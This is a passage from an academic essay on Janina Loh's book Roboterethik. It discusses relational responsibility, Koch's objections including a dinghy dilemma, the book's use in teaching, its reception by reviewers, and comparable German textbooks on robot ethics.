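In *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020) argue that it is not enough to drop the missing subject or replace it with a system or a network. The five elements follow from the definition of responsibility as answerability, so anyone who keeps that definition must also keep all five and the properties each requires. Coeckelbergh and Loh therefore call for a "truly social-relational" concept, with a radically different role for the addressee. They count networks among the inadequate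 repairs, which suggests that Loh no longer thought the responsibility network was enough.

### The crash again

Loh's best example of relational responsibility, in the 2019 article, comes from F. Allan Hanson and also involves a car. Two people set out to kill someone, and one of them chases the victim into the street, where a car runs the victim over. Without the car, the murder could not have happened in this way. Hanson concludes that the two people and the car are responsible together, as an "extended agency", though the car is not responsible by itself. He adds that such an agency must include a human, because only humans have the will that intentions require. Loh regards this as a relapse into the individualism that Hanson had criticised. It may also be the most sensible part of his proposal, because nobody could demand an explanation from cars alone.

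In the cyclist case, we would traditionally ask which person failed, and the owner, who was reading, is an obvious suspect. A relational account would also include why the owner was reading. Perhaps the car had driven faultlessly for months, and the advertisements had promised a relaxing journey. The car helped to make the owner inattentive, and owners like this one encouraged the company to sell cars that need less attention. Blaming the owner alone would leave these conditions in place. It would make more sense to change the warnings, the advertisements and perhaps the cycle lane as well.

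This improves how one investigates the accident, but it changes less than the theory seems to imply. Courts and accident investigators already consider circumstances. Loh also says that individuals can still be responsible for their actions, and that circumstances don't excuse everything. If so, the relational account adds to the individual one but doesn't replace it, although the word "exclusively" on page 187 suggests otherwise.

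Schwerzmann raises a related objection to critical posthumanism, that being entangled in a situation is different from taking responsibility for a decision. Decisions do happen, and some people's decisions have far more effect than others'. Ignoring these differences also means ignoring power. In the crash, the company would have good reason to welcome the idea that the owner, the cyclist, the road and the car all share responsibility. Loh does pay attention to power, and asks in the podcast who sets each robot's tasks and who has authority over it. But those questions are about particular people and institutions, and the traditional account is well suited to such questions.

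### Koch's objections

Bernhard Koch argues that critical posthumanists need essentialism, because without it there are no victims of wrongdoing. We can call the cyclist a victim only if we regard her as a being in her own right who can be hurt. If she is only one part of an entangled whole, it is hard to say who suffered the wrong.

Loh's 2019 article contains a fairly good reply. The inclusive approaches aim to make people aware of the harm that particular versions of essentialism and the subject-object distinction cause, not to end either in general. When Bareis asked in the podcast whether it would become impossible to tell humans from machines, Loh repeated this, saying that completely dissolving the categories was not desirable and that people who want to call themselves human should go on doing so. The cyclist can therefore remain a victim. But Loh doesn't say which essentialist claims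 are acceptable. The ability to suffer would be an obvious candidate, but according to Koch, the book also criticizes pathocentrism, the view that bases moral status on that ability (p. 110).

Koch also asks by what criteria readers should take a position. He worries that if people must keep renegotiating the criteria, robots might one day vote to disregard personhood and feel entitled to exterminate us. He also asks whether an inclusive discourse would exclude people who still hold essentialist views. This last worry is easy to answer, because one can reject an opinion without excluding the person who holds it. The worry about criteria is more serious. Loh writes that radical social constructivism, on which all norms are human inventions, is not the only alternative to radical objectivism (p. 124). Koch replies that it would have been interesting to learn where Loh stands between the two.

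Loh gave part of an answer in the podcast. Asked about limits, Loh called for an unconditional one wherever robots lead to discrimination or hatred against people. This fixed criterion would rule out Koch's robot uprising. But Loh doesn't explain why this limit is non-negotiable when so many others are open to question. The natural explanation, that discrimination hurts and degrades people, again relies on what people are like.

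Koch's sharpest example builds on Loh's discussion of people who form sexual attachments to objects, such as their phones (p. 82). In the example, such a person is in a dinghy when the phone and a child fall overboard. On the traditional theories, the owner may not save the phone and let the child drown, because the phone has only instrumental value. But Loh writes in the 2019 article that the inclusive approaches place all other beings on the same level as humans, as "morally equal companions". If that includes the phone, equality gives the owner no reason to save the child first.

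A relational thinker could reply that we have deeper relations with children than with phones. This is usually true, but suppose that the child is an orphan whom nobody on board has met, while the owner loves the phone. In the podcast, Loh describes such attachments as an ability, not a defect, and one can agree. The owner should still save the child, because the child can drown, whereas the phone can only break. That reason doesn't depend on anyone's relationship to either.

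Loh's best defence is that the inclusive approaches only supplement the traditional ones (pp. 197 and 201–202). Koch finds this hard to accept, and the wording on page 187 supports his objection, since responsibility can't belong exclusively to interactions and also to individuals. The defence works if we read the relational account more modestly, as a way to find out how a harm came about and how to prevent the next one. After the crash, the company's designers could use it while the court decides who pays. In the dinghy there is no time to redesign anything, so the decision has to rest on the traditional theories alone.

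## How is the book used in teaching, and how was it received?

Koch's dinghy example would work well in a seminar, and so would much of the book he was criticising, especially the tables that compare the positions. Koch mentions one on page 73, about whether Paro is a moral agent, and another on page 95, about moral patients. A teacher could have students fill in a blank version of a table after reading the section and then compare their answers with Loh's. Students would probably disagree most about iCub, because its place depends on what each theorist means by autonomy.

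Students writing an essay might want to start with the two short "critical interim reviews" (pp. 121–125 and 198–203). Much of the book reports other people's views, but here Loh gives a view of the whole debate. Lenhart found that this sceptical look back made it easier to stay oriented.

Chapter 1 needs the least preparation. On work, Loh asks what separates good work from alienated work, how education would have to change to prepare people for automation, and whether a society could do without work and live on an unconditional basic income. Loh leaves these questions open, so a class can take them up directly. On driving, Loh discusses the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill a group of people unless someone diverts it towards one track worker. Loh says the problem is only a way to examine our intuitions, though people often treat it as a riddle we have to solve before we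 can think about allowing self-driving cars. A teacher can therefore keep changing the numbers and watch when students change their minds, without having to give the right answer at the end.

### The plea for ethics education

In the introduction, Loh says that German-speaking countries did not yet have compulsory ethics courses for future roboticists or further training for companies (p. 12). The plea in chapter 4 returns to this. According to Lenhart, it also covers ethics and computer science lessons at school, and Loh hopes that better teaching would stop people swinging between outright rejection and unlimited enthusiasm. The call for better teaching follows from Loh's opening argument that technology is not neutral, because engineers who can build values into a machine without noticing need to learn to recognise them.

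Noticing a moral problem may not be enough, however. Suppose an engineer has taken the course and realises that a sex robot whose refusals the user can override might teach the wrong lesson. The engineer still has to persuade a manager who wants to sell it, and the manager may worry that a competitor will sell one anyway. Training companies as well as students helps a little, because the manager will at least have heard the argument before. But education can't replace binding rules when ignoring a moral problem is profitable.

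The book is also not ideal for the people its last chapter addresses. A review quoted by the bookseller Schweitzer describes it as a paperback for academic readers. A computer science teacher with two lessons for the topic could use the driving cases in chapter 1, but could hardly use the ninety pages on moral status.

### Which courses have used it?

Loh taught some of this material before the book came out, and that teaching influenced the book. Loh's handout *Roboterethik* (2018), written for a workshop on the ethics of technology in Salzburg, traces the word "robot" to the Čapek brothers and cites Misselhorn's definition. Both return in the book's introduction, where Loh also thanks the Vienna students whose conversations enriched it. It is much harder to find out how far the book has influenced anyone else's teaching.

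In the summer term of 2021, staff from Ulm and Freiburg taught a seminar that assigned a chapter by Loh rather than this book. The syllabus, Lindner, Nebel and Müller's *Seminar: Ethics of AI* (2021), lists Loh's "Arbeitsfelder der Roboterethik" for the topic "What is robot ethics?". The nine-page chapter comes from a 2019 handbook on human-machine interaction that Müller co-edited, which may partly explain the choice. Its short length probably mattered too, since most topics in the syllabus have only one text.

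The seminar covered much of the same material as Loh's second chapter, but students read the original texts. They read Misselhorn on machines as moral agents, Gunkel on machines as moral patients, Coeckelbergh on robot rights, and Joanna Bryson's essay *Robots Should Be Slaves* as the case against such rights. Such a class has less need of a survey, although Loh's tables could help students see how the texts relate.

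The number of courses that have assigned the book is unknown. Universities often keep reading lists on internal platforms, so a lack of public listings doesn't prove that nobody teaches it. It could be used in courses such as TUM's *Robo Ethics (Ethical Challenges of Autonomous Machines)* (2021), a German-language seminar in Munich, and TUM's *Ethical Robot Systems* (2025), a lecture course in English, but the existence of these courses doesn't show that anyone there assigned it.

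The lack of an English translation is one obstacle to using the book in teaching. *Ethics in Social Robotics*, a master's seminar taught in English at Universität Bremen, is built around Carme Torras's science fiction novel *The Vestigial Heart*. The seminar's further reading includes Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* but nothing by Loh. Because the seminar is optional, students with no interest in ethics can still qualify without it, so it doesn't fill the gap that Loh complained about in 2019.

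In June 2024, Loh gave a guest lecture on robots and morality in a series on technology and environmental ethics. The announcement, Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg's *Janina Loh* (2024), quotes Loh as saying that "technology is never neutral", the argument that opens the book.

### What the reviewers thought

Most of the reviews appeared outside philosophy journals. Lenhart reviewed the book for a media education journal, Bareis for a technology assessment journal, Koch for a theological journal and Decker for a sociological one. The sociology site Soziopolis also published a review, *Responsive Roboter?* (2021). Bareis and Decker both approved of the book, but they worked at the same technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe, so their opinions are not fully independent.

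The reviewers disagreed about how easy the book is to follow. Bareis says the tables make it considerably easier to keep an overview, while Lenhart still lost track now and then. Koch, in *Loh, Janina: Roboterethik* (2021), is harsher, finding the book laborious in places because Loh spends so much of it reporting and commenting on other authors. These authors don't all mean the same thing by "responsibility" or "human agency", which can confuse readers, although Koch grants that Loh is well aware of this.

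Koch also objects to the repetition. He notes that Loh criticizes Sullins once in each of the two main chapters, and that pages 136 and 146 both cite Günter Wilhelms's remark that terms like "system responsibility" are makeshift ways of talking about responsibility that no person bears. Repeating the criticism of Sullins is harmless or even useful for teaching, because a student assigned only chapter 3 needs to read it there. Repeating Wilhelms's remark within ten pages is harder to defend. Koch suspects that an editor less familiar with these debates would have improved the book.

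Frühbauer (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz, Autonomie und Verantwortung*, thinks more highly of the book's structure than Koch does. He contrasts the systematic accounts of Loh and Misselhorn with Oliver Bendel's foundation for machine ethics, which he thinks lacks rigour. Frühbauer and Koch may both be right. Chapters 2 and 3 follow the same plan, which makes the book easy to follow but also means that readers meet some of the same authors twice.

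Koch complains that Loh doesn't work through applied questions, such as whether society should allow sex robots and under what conditions. Decker calls Loh's choice of five fields clever because they raise almost the full range of ethical questions, and household or toy robots raise similar ones. These judgments are compatible, since Decker praises the questions Loh raises and Koch wants more answers. But Koch's complaint is a little too strong, because Loh does take a position on what a self-driving car should do in an emergency. Loh also describes a European proposal to treat some learning robots as "electronic persons" with their own assets and compulsory liability insurance.

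Koch's other complaint about coverage, that Loh hardly considers the ethics of risk, seems right, at least for the pages on driving. Loh writes that human error causes about 90 percent of road accidents and that even the best self-driving cars will have some. This raises the question of how many accidents are acceptable. May a maker put a car on public roads if it is probably safer than a human driver but has not been tested for long, when it might hurt cyclists who never agreed to the experiment? Regulators have to answer this for every car they approve. Loh instead discusses the principles for a single emergency and the trolley problem, a situation that few cars will ever face.

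Decker's essay, which also reviews a collection on care robotics edited by Hergesell, Maibaum and Meister, contains a good example of the applied work that a teacher would have to find outside Loh's book. He explains that researchers often choose a robot, such as an arm attached to a nursing bed, when they apply for funding. They then consult nurses and patients, who can suggest changes to the arm but can't conclude that another machine, or no machine at all, would help more. Loh's case of the old woman who refuses her tablets starts later, when the robot is already in her home.

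Bareis cares less about applications. He is glad that Loh questions how far ethics can take theories such as virtue ethics and utilitarianism for granted, rather than surveying them again. He recommends the book particularly to readers who think that morality requires consciousness and feelings, because it will force them to defend that belief. This is a good reason to assign it to philosophy students, though beginners might struggle to question theories they haven't learned yet.

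Students might also get a slightly one-sided impression. Lenhart says that Loh doesn't directly rate the inclusive approaches but seems quite sympathetic to them. Loh goes further in a passage that Koch quotes, calling the traditional picture of the human being primarily Western, white, heterosexual and male (p. 41). Few defenders of the tradition would describe it that way. A teacher could balance this by adding a text from the other side, such as Bryson's essay.

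The most favourable comments come from the publisher's selection. Suhrkamp's rights page quotes Johanna Seifert, who called the book "readily comprehensible and enlightening" in *Philosophie Magazin*, and the site bulletin.ch, which praised its "extremely detailed and balanced presentation". Seifert directly contradicts Koch on how easy the book is to understand. Suhrkamp had an obvious interest in quoting her rather than him, so the quotation shows only that at least one reviewer found the book easy. The bulletin.ch sentence, as quoted in German on Schweitzer's page, begins by describing the paperback's academic readership. The English version replaces this description with "[The book]", so foreign publishers don't see the reviewer's only hint that the book might be demanding.

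### Other German introductions

German-speaking teachers had few textbooks on the subject before 2018. Frühbauer notes that a 2011 handbook of applied ethics had no entry on machine ethics or robot ethics. Misselhorn's *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* came out in 2018, and Loh's book and Bartneck, Lütge and colleagues' *Ethik in KI und Robotik* followed in 2019.

Misselhorn explains more of the technology than Loh does. Frühbauer draws on her account of artificial neural networks, which are mathematical models loosely based on groups of nerve cells, and of behaviour-based AI, which starts from a body that senses and moves. He also refers readers to her book (pp. 136–204) for applied questions, such as those about self-driving cars, weapons and care robots. Her book is probably the better choice for a course in which students try to design a moral machine, especially since she has her own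 plan for a care robot. Loh compares a wider range of theories and discusses posthumanism at much greater length.

Teachers can adopt Loh's scheme without the posthumanism. Frühbauer uses Loh's distinction between moral agents and moral patients to discuss machine autonomy, and leaves out the inclusive approaches.

Bartneck and colleagues cover many more practical topics than Loh does. After introducing AI and ethics, they discuss fairness, liability, business risks, privacy, self-driving cars and weapons. They spend sixteen pages on self-driving cars, as many as Loh gives all five fields of robotics together. Privacy gets an eighteen-page chapter, while no chapter or section heading in Loh's book mentions it. But responsibility and liability get only ten pages, compared with Loh's seventy-eight, and machine ethics gets about seven. Koch contrasts their focus on practical matters with Loh's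 focus on moral status and responsibility. Their book would be little help in a philosophy seminar on whether anyone can wrong Paro, but it would suit the engineers and companies in Loh's closing plea better than Loh's own book would.
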